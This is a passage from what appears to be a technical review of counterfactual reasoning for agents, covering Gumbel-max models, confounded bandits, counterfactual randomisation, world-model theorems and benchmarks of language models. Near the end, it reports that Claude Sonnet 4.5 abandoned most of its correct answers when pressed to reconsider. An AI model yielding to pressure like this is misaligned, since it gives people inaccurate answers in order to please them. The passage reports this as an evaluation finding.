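This reproduces any set of probabilities exactly. The scores g_j are the background variables, and both worlds share them. To compute a counterfactual, we draw many sets of scores, keep the sets that produce the outcome that occurred, replace the probabilities with those for the other act, and see which outcome now has the highest total. In the example, outcome 2 would have occurred again with probability about 0.77, and outcome 4 with probability about 0.23.

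Outcomes 1 and 3 are impossible because the model has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, another act could have produced a different outcome j only if switching to that act multiplies j's probability by more than it multiplies i's. Switching to the second act leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged, multiplies that of outcome 3 by about 0.83 and multiplies that of outcome 4 by 2.5, so only outcome 4 can replace outcome 2.

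With two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, which here means that a restart never prevents an outage. On a night with an outage and no restart, a restart would have multiplied the probability of an outage by 2.8 and the probability of no outage by 0.8, so stability implies that there would still have been an outage. The Gumbel-max model therefore gives 0.64 for the engineer's question. Anyone who uses it for a server with memory leaks rules out the leaks' effect without examining the server.

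Oberst and Sontag state that data alone cannot distinguish their mechanism from any other that yields the same probabilities, and they recommend studying how much the answers depend on the choice of mechanism. They did not know of another model that satisfies stability and can represent any set of probabilities, but they did not prove that none exists. Even if theirs were the only one, real-world processes might not satisfy stability.

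Their own use of the model is fairly modest. They simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recorded 1,000 courses of treatment under a near-optimal policy. They hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, then learned a new policy from the remaining data. Two standard evaluation methods, which use only the recorded data, rated the new policy as better than the old one, although it was much worse. The Gumbel-max counterfactuals overrated the new policy just as much on average, but they identified the 10% of patients who had died and who, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. The counterfactual for one such patient was wrong, but it led the investigators to the patient's full chart, which showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

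### Ranges for sequences of decisions

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, give a range of answers to a counterfactual question instead of a single one. A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent making a series of decisions. At each step the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The range covers what could have happened under other actions, given the steps that actually happened, according to every causal model that fits these probabilities.

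In principle, one can find the range by linear programming, as Tian and Pearl did. But the background variable at each step now needs a value for every way of assigning a next state to each state-action pair, which means 10²⁰ values for only ten states and two actions. Lally and colleagues prove that the bounds still reduce to short formulas if no hidden factor influences both the actions and the outcomes.

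The ranges can be too wide to be useful, but two assumptions can narrow them. The first is counterfactual stability. The second, called counterfactual monotonicity, says that an observed outcome cannot be less likely in the imagined case than it ordinarily would be there, and that an outcome that could have occurred but did not cannot be more likely. In a small example, a system could have moved to state 0, 1 or 2, and it moved to state 1. From a different starting state, it would ordinarily have moved to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Without assumptions, the counterfactual probability of each of these two moves can be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65, which violates monotonicity by making state 2 more likely. With both assumptions, the probabilities are exactly 0.4 and 0.6. This precision comes entirely from the assumptions,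 which data cannot confirm here, just as data could not confirm the Gumbel-max model.

Lally and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks (GridWorld and Frozen Lake), a sepsis simulation and an aircraft control task. They ran GridWorld in a more predictable version (p = 0.9) and a less predictable one (p = 0.4). For each task, they computed one policy that maximises reward under the worst causal model within the bounds, and another that maximises reward under the Gumbel-max model. They then calculated how well each would do in its own worst case, averaged over 100 observed sequences:

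| Task | Average width of range, with both assumptions | Average width, without them | Worst-case reward, robust policy | Worst-case reward, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, p = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 346 | 304 |
| GridWorld, p = 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.65 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.138 | 0.140 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.31 | 0.36 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.18 | 0.19 | −99 | −221 |

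In these tasks, the assumptions narrow the ranges only slightly, so most of the information comes from the probabilities themselves, unlike in the small example. The ranges are much wider in the less predictable version of GridWorld than in the other one, because causal models can differ more when the same action leads to more varied results.

As expected, the robust policy has the better worst case, since Lally and colleagues designed it to. In some cases, though, the Gumbel-max policy does better on average. It did so after one sepsis sequence that ended in catastrophe, although neither policy reliably improved on what had actually happened. Computing the ranges was between 4 and 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model. The method assumes the probabilities are known, but in practice someone usually has to estimate them.

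In another test, on the less predictable GridWorld, they used sequences recorded under one policy to predict the average reward of a better one. The ranges contained the true average, and the Gumbel-max estimate was close to it. Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging counterfactual rewards over all the observed sequences gives the new policy's expected reward, which is an interventional quantity. Any causal model with the right probabilities will therefore get the average right, even if it is wrong about every individual case, so the test does not show that the Gumbel-max model's answers about individual cases are correct.

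### Dawid's objection

If no possible trial can distinguish two models, one may doubt whether there is any fact about which is correct. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, makes the best-known argument of this kind. He objects that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check assumptions about it, even though conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He argues that counterfactuals are unnecessary for predicting the effects of an act, and potentially misleading. He also endorses what he calls Jeffreys's Law, the principle that mathematically different models should lead to the same inferences if observation cannot distinguish them. Models A and B of the coin-toss server violate this principle, because observation cannot distinguish them but their counterfactual inferences differ as much as possible.

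In his published reply, Pearl uses two questions about aspirin from Dawid's paper. The first is "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" The second is "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" A trial can answer the first. Pearl argues that the second is testable too, if we read it as a prediction. Someone whose headache went away because of aspirin should be more likely than average to benefit from aspirin next time, and we can check this by following the same people through many headaches. This test assumes that whatever makes a person responsive to aspirin stays the same over time.

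The assumption is only partly true of the server. A hidden fault may well persist until someone repairs it, so restarting the server again would be informative. But a power cut is temporary, so tomorrow's power supply is weak evidence about tonight's. Tian and Pearl similarly consider constant background conditions a reasonable assumption for physical devices and patients' genes, but less reasonable for economies.

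Pearl also argues that Dawid's warning is self-defeating, because a counterfactual conclusion either has practical consequences that can be used to test it or has none, in which case being wrong about it does no harm. But it seems that a conclusion can have practical consequences that don't test it. A court's finding that the restart caused the outage, for example, may cost the company a lot of money without ever leading to an observation that would show the court was mistaken.

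Pearl argues more persuasively that Dawid's principle is a reasonable demand to place on questions rather than on models. We should ask whether the data and assumptions identify the answer to a particular question, and we can use unobservable quantities if they help us find out. In the drug lawsuit, the data identify the answer without any assumptions about how the drug works. The data from the randomised restarts do not identify the answer, but they rule out any value below 0.64. An experimenter can also sample some counterfactual quantities directly, for instance by recording what an agent intends to do before assigning it an act at random.

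The two sides may not differ much on questions about the effects of acts. Dawid's *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2021) develops his alternative, which treats causal inference as an aid to making decisions. *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Richardson and Robins, 2023) shows that an essentially equivalent reformulation of this alternative corresponds to an approach based on potential responses. Dawid's objection is strongest against claims that combine outcomes from two worlds, such as the probability of necessity.

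With software, engineers can sometimes get around the objection. Suppose the coin-toss server is a simulation, and U comes from a random number generator whose starting value, or seed, is in the log. The engineer can run the program again with the same seed but without the restart. She then sees both outcomes for the same value of U, and one comparison is enough to tell model A from model B.

The answer she gets may depend on details nobody thought important. If the program chooses among several outcomes by laying their probabilities end to end along a line, its counterfactuals can change with the order in which a programmer listed the outcomes. A rerun, like a copy of the server's disk, helps only if it reproduces that night's conditions, including things like the exact timing of customers' requests.

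## How agents use counterfactuals to choose and to learn

An agent that compares acts by their expected utility usually needs only interventional answers. Most trial-and-error learning also relies on such answers, since the agent tries each act many times and estimates its effect from the average result. But these averages can leave out useful evidence, because an agent's inclination to perform an act may itself indicate how the act will turn out.

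### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Which machine a gambler prefers depends on whether he is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. Each is true half the time, independently of the other. Gamblers don't know that these things influence them, but the casino does, and its machines detect drunkenness and adjust the odds:

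| Gambler | Lights | Gambler prefers | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | off | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | off | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A gambler who follows his inclination wins 10% of the time when sober and 20% when drunk, or 15% overall. The law requires the machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so inspectors run a trial, assigning gamblers to machines at random. In the trial, each machine pays out 30% of the time, the average of its column. The casino therefore passes the inspection, even though its ordinary customers win at half the required rate.

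Standard learning algorithms do no better than the inspectors. Thompson sampling, for example, keeps a probability distribution over each machine's payout rate, draws a rate at random from each distribution and plays the machine with the higher draw. Both machines pay 0.30 on average when the algorithm chooses, so it has no basis for favouring either one.

A better strategy is for the gambler to always play the machine he was not about to play. If he is about to play M1, he must be in the first or last row of the table, where M2 would pay 0.50 or 0.40. If he is about to play M2, he is in one of the middle rows, where M1 would pay 0.50 or 0.40. By switching, he will win 45% of the time without ever finding out what influences him.

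In general, an agent that is about to perform x' should perform the act x that maximises

E[Y_x | X = x']

where Y is the payoff. An ordinary planner maximises E[Y | do(X=x)], which averages over all occasions, whatever the agent was inclined to do. The new rule is counterfactual because it sets X to x on occasions when X would otherwise have been x'. Unlike the engineer's question about the outage, it does not depend on knowing the outcome, so the agent can use it before acting. It treats the inclination as evidence and the final act as an intervention, a separation that is harder to maintain in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the final act itself.

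With two machines, a gambler can work out the 0.45 from the casino's records and the inspectors' trial. Half of the people the inspectors sent to M2 would have chosen it anyway, and they win 15% of the time. The overall win rate for people sent to M2 is 30%, so the other half must win 45% of the time. This assumes that sending someone to the machine they would have chosen anyway does not change the outcome, which is the composition property of structural counterfactuals. With three machines the calculation fails, because each machine's average in the trial then includes two unknown rates instead of one.

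Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds each. They measured regret, the winnings an algorithm loses by not always playing the better machine. Ordinary Thompson sampling had an average regret of about 150. A version that treated the gambler's inclination as one more observation had a regret of 11, and one that also started from the records of ordinary play had 0.9.

They also simulated a second casino, in which M1 has the higher win rate in the records (0.40 against 0.15) and M2 has a slightly higher win rate in a randomised trial (0.375 against 0.35). Neither machine is the right choice every time. Playing against one's inclination again wins 45% of the time. The three algorithms had regrets of about 84, 13 and 5.

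Most of the improvement came from recording the inclination, which a standard algorithm can use like any other observation. One could therefore describe the strategy as ordinary planning with a well-chosen observation. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, object to this description because an ordinary observation remains available when an experimenter assigns acts at random, whereas the agent's own choice is normally lost. This difference seems to matter mainly for data collection, since nobody can condition on an intention that the experiment erased.

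The AI operator could be in the gambler's position. Suppose it is inclined to restart the server on 40% of nights, including every night with the hidden fault, though it has no explicit record of the fault. Its inclination is independent of unrelated failures. If it restarted every night, there would be an outage on 28% of nights overall, but on 55% of the nights when it was inclined to restart and 10% of the others. If the company considers a restart worthwhile whenever the risk of an outage is below 40%, an operator that uses the average risk will restart every night, while one that takes its inclination into account will restart only on nights when it is not inclined to.

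The rule works only while the relationship between the hidden factors and the operator's inclinations stays the same. If the company retrains the operator on the results, the operator's inclinations may change, and the old figures would then no longer apply.

### Interrupting the agent before it acts

To learn these payoffs for any number of acts, an experimenter can use a procedure called counterfactual randomisation. In an ordinary randomised trial, the assigned act replaces whatever the agent would have done, and nobody learns what that was. Here, the experimenter keeps a record of it:

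1. She lets the agent deliberate until it is about to act.
2. She interrupts it and records the act it intends, x'.
3. She picks an act x at random and has the agent perform it.
4. She records the payoff, and after many rounds averages the payoffs separately for each pair of intended and performed acts.

After enough rounds, the agent can stop randomising and choose the act with the highest average reward for its current intention. An agent may change its intention while it deliberates, and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee count only the last one before it acts. For a software agent, this requires a definite point between selecting an act and carrying it out, such as when the agent has proposed a command and is waiting for approval.

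Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best policy that takes intentions into account is never worse than the best policy that ignores them. The two are equally good if no hidden factor influences both the intention and the payoff. They extend the result to sequences of decisions and show that in some environments an algorithm that ignores intentions loses a fixed amount per round on average, however long it learns.

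This is a reason to keep people involved in automated systems even when the system makes the final decision. A store manager may respond to signs of demand that an automated ordering system does not detect. Her intended order then gives the system useful information, even if the best response is to do the opposite, and the company loses that information if it removes her. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and optimality, and formulate a planning problem in which a system may use human input for only a limited share of the time. A self-driving car, for example, might consult the driver for at most 10% of the journey.

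### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Counterfactual randomisation samples a quantity that many researchers had thought experiments could not sample. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) ask which other counterfactual distributions an experimenter can sample. They call a distribution realisable if some sequence of physical actions produces samples from it. A distribution can be realisable even if it is not identifiable from other data.

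Their main assumption is that each case can go through each causal mechanism only once, just as the patients who took the drug in a trial cannot repeat the trial without it. Given a diagram of what causes what and a list of the available interventions, their algorithm determines whether a distribution is realisable. They prove that it always gives the right answer.

They also give a simpler test for an experimenter who can perform every intervention the diagram allows, including showing different values of a variable to each mechanism that uses it. She lists every variable needed to produce the quantities she wants to observe together. She can sample their joint distribution if and only if no variable appears in the list under two different conditions.

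The casino example passes this test because it requires the gambler's intended machine and a single payoff. The probability of necessity fails it because it combines two outcomes from the same night, and Dawid's objection applies best to claims of this kind.

Some realisable distributions involve two conflicting suppositions. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a college that uses one AI model to screen applicants for admission and another for financial aid. The college wants to know whether race affects who passes the first screening but fails the second. It can send the two models copies of the same CV under names that suggest different races. This samples the admission decision under one race together with the aid decision under another, while running each model only once per applicant.

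In simulations, nearly half of the classifiers trained with ordinary interventional measures of fairness exceeded a 5% threshold for discrimination on the counterfactual measure, while classifiers trained on the counterfactual measure nearly always stayed within that threshold. The method assumes that the models can infer race only from the name, which is more plausible for a standardised CV than for an essay.

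An agent can also use such samples to choose better. In another of their examples, a woman wants to stay within a daily limit on social media, and each evening she uses either her phone or her computer. The platform exploits her habits. She compares four strategies:

| Strategy | Share of days within her limit |
|---|---|
| Follow her inclination | 65% |
| Choose a device at random | 70% |
| Choose according to which device she intended to use | 75% |
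| Also log in on a random device first, and take into account which advertisement appears | 80% |

The advertisement is a second clue to the hidden factors that the platform exploits. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that no better strategy is available in bandit problems with this structure, because most of the more detailed counterfactuals are not realisable. In practice, the experimenter needs to know the causal diagram and be able to intervene in these ways, and she often can't.

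Greater experimental freedom also gives an agent more options to explore. Suppose two mechanisms use the same input variable and, for each mechanism, the agent can leave the input alone or set it to either of two values. The agent then has nine options, compared with three if both mechanisms must receive the same value. With ten mechanisms, it has 59,049. Park and Lee show how to discard options that the causal diagram shows to be redundant or never better than another, while keeping at least one optimal option. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) study what else one can calculate, or at least bound, from data that include samples of this kind.

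### Replaying logged episodes under another policy

Agents can also learn from what they have already done. Suppose the company has a log of the operator's nights and a causal model of the server, and wants to evaluate a new policy. It could simulate the new policy from scratch, drawing fresh background variables each time, or it could replay each logged night by Pearl's three steps, with the new policy in place of the old one. In 2018, Lars Buesing and colleagues at DeepMind introduced counterfactually guided policy search, a training method in which an agent improves its policy on episodes replayed in this second way.

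Oberst and Sontag proved that both methods give the same average over many nights if the model is correct. Replay has the advantage that real episodes can partly correct a model with the wrong probabilities. Suppose the operator has restarted the server every night, and the new policy is never to restart it. Unrelated failures occur on 10% of nights, so outages would occur on 10% of nights under the new policy, but the rate in the company's model is 5%.

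A simulation from scratch would therefore predict outages on 5% of nights. In a replay, the nights without an outage had no unrelated failure, so the new policy has no outage on them either. On the 28% of nights with an outage, the model assigns a probability of 0.05/0.24, or about 0.21, to an unrelated failure. The replay predicts outages on 5.8% of nights, which is only slightly better. If the log also records whether the hidden fault was present, the prediction rises to 9%. The wrong starting probability matters less when more is known about the background of each episode.

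Errors in the equations are more serious, because replay can get the average right and still be wrong about which nights would have gone differently. On the server with memory leaks, a restart causes an outage on 28% of nights and prevents one on another 10%. If the company uses the engineer's original equation, in which restarts never prevent outages, the replay correctly predicts outages on 10% of nights without restarts. But it places all of them on nights that actually had an outage, when they would really have happened on the nights when the restart prevented one. An operator that used the replay to learn when restarts are worthwhile would underestimate how many outages they caused and miss the ones they prevented.

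The same problem arises for robots, where the background includes friction, the exact position of an object and how two surfaces touch. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) points out that two models can match on all visible trajectories but attribute a given one to different hidden disturbances, so their replays differ.

One shortcut for estimating what a different action would have done is to reuse the prediction error from the action taken. Suppose a model predicts that a push will move a block 10 cm, and the block moves 8 cm. If the disturbance subtracts 2 cm from any push, a stronger push with a predicted distance of 20 cm would have moved the block 18 cm. But if extra friction reduces every distance by a fifth, the stronger push would have moved it 16 cm. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) notes that the shortcut is valid when disturbances add to the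 outcome, but can fail when they multiply it or when objects come into contact.

### Checked alternatives in a language agent's memory

A language agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a database or code editor. Its environment can often be copied, so the agent can try a different action from the same starting state instead of inferring the background conditions.

*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) uses this to build a memory of corrections. When an action fails, the system proposes up to four small changes to it and tests each one from a copy or reset of the original state. The test might involve running a program's test suite, running a proof checker or comparing database results. If a change improves the score by enough, the system stores the original action, the corrected action, the test results and the conditions under which the correction applies.

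For example, an agent asked for people aged at least 18 might write a database query with "age > 18", which leaves out those who are exactly 18. The system tests "age >= 18", confirms that the result improves and stores the correction for requests that include the boundary. On a later task, a separately trained component decides which stored correction, if any, to give the agent. The language model does not change.

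With the model gpt-oss-120b, the memory raised scores by an average of 12.6 percentage points across 12 benchmarks and two kinds of agent. Across two language models, it reduced the tokens used on tasks by 7.7% to 42%, excluding the training of the component that selects corrections. The gains shrank when Pu and colleagues removed the checks or the lasting memory. Corrections could also cause errors on similar-looking tasks. For example, "age >= 18" is wrong if the request is for people strictly above 18.

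The size of the gain needs independent confirmation because some of the comparisons are erratic. For instance, letting one of the agents generate extra candidate answers lowered its coding score from 48.7 to 38.1. The checks also show only that a different query would have returned a better result from that state, not how the rest of the agent's work would have gone.

### Two methods that share the name

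Some well-known methods have "counterfactual" in their names but do not reconstruct what would have happened in a particular case. One is counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007 for games with hidden information, and which later became the basis of strong poker programs. At each decision point, the algorithm calculates how much better each action would have done than the current strategy:

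regret(a) = v(a) − v(current strategy)

Here v is an expected payoff, weighted by how likely chance and the other players are to lead to that point if the player does everything possible to reach it. The name comes from this last supposition. The algorithm adds up the regrets over many rounds and plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals are −2 for folding, 3 for calling and 1 for raising, it calls three times out of four and raises otherwise. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

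The calculation uses the known rules of the game and averages over the cards the opponent might hold. It does not compute what would have happened in a hand already played, given the cards the opponent actually had.

The other method is the counterfactual baseline that Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017 for training teams of agents. When a team shares one reward, it is hard to tell how much each member contributed. The method takes the team's expected reward Q for the acts that everyone performed, then subtracts the average it would expect if one agent had drawn its act afresh from its policy π while the others acted as they did:

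A(a) = Q(a, others) − Σ_b π(b) · Q(b, others)

Suppose the team's expected reward is 10 if the operator restarts the server and 6 if it waits, and the operator's policy is to restart 75% of the time. The baseline is 9, so restarting gets a credit of 1 and waiting gets −3. The method holds the other agents' actions fixed, as a counterfactual would, but Q is an average over all the random events that could follow. If the server failed that night because of a power cut, the comparison does not assume that the power cut still happens.

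## Whether trained systems can reason counterfactually

In most methods described so far, people supply the counterfactual part, for instance by giving the agent a causal model or interrupting it before it acts. A system trained only to do well at its tasks might also learn the necessary knowledge on its own. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind show that sufficiently capable agents must learn a good deal about causes, but neither guarantees that they learn enough to answer the engineer's question about the outage.

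### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that must make good decisions after its environment changes. Each change fixes a variable at some value or transforms it by a rule that ignores the other variables, and changes can also occur at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred but is not retrained. They prove that if the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions reveal what causes what, and with what probabilities, among all the variables that influence its utility.

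The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose a maintenance script restarts the server, and the operator decides only whether to put a technician on standby. Standby costs 1. An outage costs 4 without a technician and nothing with one, so the operator should order standby whenever the probability of an outage is above 0.25.

We now tell the operator that someone will deliberately cause an outage with probability q, and that otherwise the night will go ahead without a restart. If p is the usual probability of an outage without a restart, the probability tonight is

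q + (1 − q)p

If the operator starts ordering standby when q passes 1/6, p must be 0.10. To find the outage rate with a restart, we instead say that someone will prevent any outage with probability q, and that otherwise the script will restart the server. If the operator stops ordering standby when q passes about 0.11, that rate must be 0.28.

The company found these same two rates by randomising restarts, and they are consistent with any probability of necessity from 0.64 to 1. The operator could therefore adapt perfectly to every change and still be unable to tell whether a particular restart caused an outage. Richens and Everitt claim that an agent's decisions are enough to answer every interventional question about the relevant variables, but they don't claim this for every counterfactual question.

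The theorem also makes the demanding assumptions that no single policy is best in every environment and that the agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its utility. The second assumption holds for ordering standby but not for restarting the server. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later extension to tasks in which the decision does affect those variables. Like the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the theorem has exceptions with zero volume. If an agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing.

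### What an agent with many goals must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the agent's goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. Each goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between such sequences. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

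The proof again infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose each restart of a running server leads to an outage with probability 0.28, independently of earlier restarts. We ask the agent to restart the server 100 times, bringing it back to normal in between, and to achieve either at most r outages or more than r, committing to one of these goals with its first action. It should choose "more than r" if r is 10 and "at most r" if r is 50. A perfect agent switches at around r = 28, so we can infer that the probability of an outage is about 0.28.

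If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The 100 restarts correspond to a goal of about 200 steps. With δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.05 of the true value. This error bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. But an agent that only needs to get the next step right may not have learned any of these probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that they cannot be inferred from the agent's behaviour on such goals, even when that behaviour is optimal.

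They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The recovered model predicts the result of an action in a given state, which is interventional knowledge about the agent's own actions. It generally does not show how variables within a state affect one another, so Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than reaching new goals does. They note that simulating counterfactuals requires further assumptions about structure. On the coin-toss server, for example, an operator could reach every goal without knowing whether restarts never affect the outcome (model A) or always change it (model B).

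Both theorems show what someone could in principle work out from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues stress that their result does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. The result also covers only fully observed environments, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it.

### Networks trained on counterfactual questions

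An agent may learn to answer counterfactual questions if its training rewards it for answering them. In 2019, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent neural network on many small, randomly generated causal systems. In each round, the agent first gathered information about a new system. It was then told that one variable would take a new value, and had to pick another variable whose value would be high. In one version, this question was about the last case the agent had seen, with the same random disturbances.

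Agents trained on the counterfactual version earned more reward than agents trained on the interventional one. The advantage came from cases where several variables had the same expected value, so the disturbances determined which was highest. We would expect this if the agents had learned to carry information about the disturbances over to the imagined case. Nobody had programmed them to do that, but their training reward depended on it.

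Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied a similar ability in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They generated sequences of number pairs from the equation y = βx + u, where β is the same throughout a sequence and u is random for each pair. The network is given the pairs, then a pointer to one of them and a new value of x. It has to estimate β from the pairs and predict what y would have been for the chosen pair with the new x. For example, if β is 2 and the pair is x = 3, y = 7, then u must have been 1, so with x = 5, y would have been 11.

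A transformer and three kinds of recurrent network all learned the task. The transformer had the lowest error and needed the fewest pairs. Without its attention layers, which let it use information from earlier in the sequence, it did no better than always guessing the average. Deeper transformers and those trained on more varied sequences did better.

This task is easier than the engineer's because, once β is known, each pair determines u exactly. The network can therefore reuse the prediction error from the observed pair. In the engineer's case, an outage after a restart is compatible with three combinations of the hidden fault and the unrelated failure.

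Miller and colleagues could also train the networks on the correct counterfactual answers, because they had generated the data themselves. No such answers exist for most real events. Their experiment therefore shows that a transformer can learn this calculation, but it doesn't show that language models learn it from ordinary text.

### Language models and familiar stories

The first tests of general-purpose language models gave mixed results. In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three levels of Pearl's ladder. They calculated the answers from causal models and put the questions into short stories, some of which used invented words. GPT-4, then a leading model, answered about 62% correctly, and about 70% when prompted to work through the formal steps.

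The same year, in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested models on familiar tasks with altered rules, such as addition in base 9, where 14 + 27 = 42. GPT-4 did much worse in base 9 than in base 10, although the method is the same. These tasks are counterfactual only in a loose sense, since they do not involve working out what would have happened in a particular case. But the results show that a high score on familiar questions can partly reflect recall.

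Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalT5k*, give the example of asking whether the Portland basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan. Jordan won six with Chicago, so a model may answer "yes" merely because it associates him with that number. Even a good answer doesn't prove that the model reasoned, because sports fans have debated this question for decades and their arguments may be in its training data. Invented stories and unusual rules make recall less likely, but they also make questions harder in other ways, so a lower score on them doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on recall for questions about real events.

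In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to locate models' errors by dividing the task into four stages. The model identifies the relevant variables, draws a graph of what causes what, finds the variable that the question changes, and works out the result. They added the necessary labels to 11 existing datasets of text, images, arithmetic and code, and tested seven models, including GPT-5.

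Models made errors even in the first stage, identifying the variables. When identifying the supposed cause, GPT-5 scored 92 out of 100 on short what-if questions but only 69 on questions about running code. For mediators, the variables through which a cause has its effect, it scored 87 and 63. On the short questions, Gemini 2.5 scored 89 for causes and 74 for mediators. A model that misses a mediator may get the wrong answer even if it reasons correctly from the variables it found.

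However, Yang and colleagues define counterfactuals in a way that ignores the actual outcome. In one of their examples, a student from a low-income family had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. To estimate the student's score with tutoring, they calculate a new study time and then a new score, using only the tutoring and the family's income. The answer is 85, and it would still be 85 if the student had actually scored 40. With Pearl's three steps, the actual score would be evidence about the student's other circumstances, such as ability or illness, and could change the answer.

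### When the right answer is "it depends"

A test can also penalise a model that reasons well. Suppose a question gives the results of the company's randomised trial and asks for the probability of necessity. If the answer key relies on monotonicity but the question doesn't state that assumption, the expected answer will be 0.64, and a model that correctly answers "between 0.64 and 1" will get no credit.

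Geng and colleagues partly avoid this problem by labelling each of their 1,241 counterfactual claims valid, invalid or conditional, where "conditional" means that the story does not settle the matter. The claim about Portland is conditional, because the team would have had different players, coaches and injuries from Chicago's. They tested five models on 200 of these cases:

| Model | Correct | Wrongly answered "conditional" | Invented a causal mechanism |
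|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.5% | 12% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.5% | 15% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.0% | 10% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 3% | 27.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 31.0% | 8% | 34.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo did best, which is surprising because it is much older than GPT-5.2. One possible reason is that Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the cases and their labels, which may favour models that judge cases similarly. None of the five models is among the newest, so the scores do not establish a limit on what current systems can do.

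A model may also abandon a correct answer under pressure. On 304 interventional questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was initially right 97% of the time, but when pressed to reconsider, it abandoned three quarters of its correct answers. It also changed all of its wrong ones, so it seems to have been responding mainly to the pressure. GPT-5.2 abandoned only 13% of its correct answers. An investigator who asks a model what caused an outage should probably not hint at the answer she expects.

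### A withdrawn claim about safer agents

An agent may also need to foresee the indirect effects of its actions. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tests whether an explicit causal structure helps a learned model predict these effects. A planner uses the model to simulate each available action for three steps, rejects actions that look unsafe, and does nothing if none remain. The structured model has a separate equation for each variable, learns which variables affect which, and treats actions as interventions.

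An earlier version of the study reported that this model reduced safety violations to 0.5%, compared with 18% for a small transformer. Madapathi has withdrawn that claim after finding two problems.

The first is that the model had not learned any causal structure. Its training penalised links between variables so heavily that it removed all of them. The true graph had eight links, so the model's empty graph had eight errors, one for each missing link. That number looked low for ten variables, and the earlier version presented it as evidence of success.

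Second, the test did not require the planner to foresee indirect effects, because every action directly set either the variable that determined safety or the one that determined success. The unsafe values were also larger than any in the models' training data, so the transformer was failing to extrapolate to large numbers. When Madapathi reran the test with unsafe values inside the training range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

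The new version uses seven simulated environments in which safety depends on the indirect effects of actions. Madapathi scores each planner on a scale from 0, for a planner that knows the true equations, to 1, for one that assumes its actions have no effect:

| Test | Structured model | Best unstructured model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, one changed at a time | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, two changed at once | 0.18 | 0.28 |
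| 20 variables, one changed at a time | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The difference in the first row is within the noise. In the second row, two variables were changed at once, which the models never saw in training. A model with a separate equation for each variable can combine what it learned about each change, which may explain its larger advantage there.

The advantage disappeared when the structured model had to learn its own variables instead of using the observed ones. It then scored 0.68 with 10 variables and 0.90 with 20, worse than any of the unstructured models. An action that should have set one observed variable changed an internal variable that did not correspond to it.

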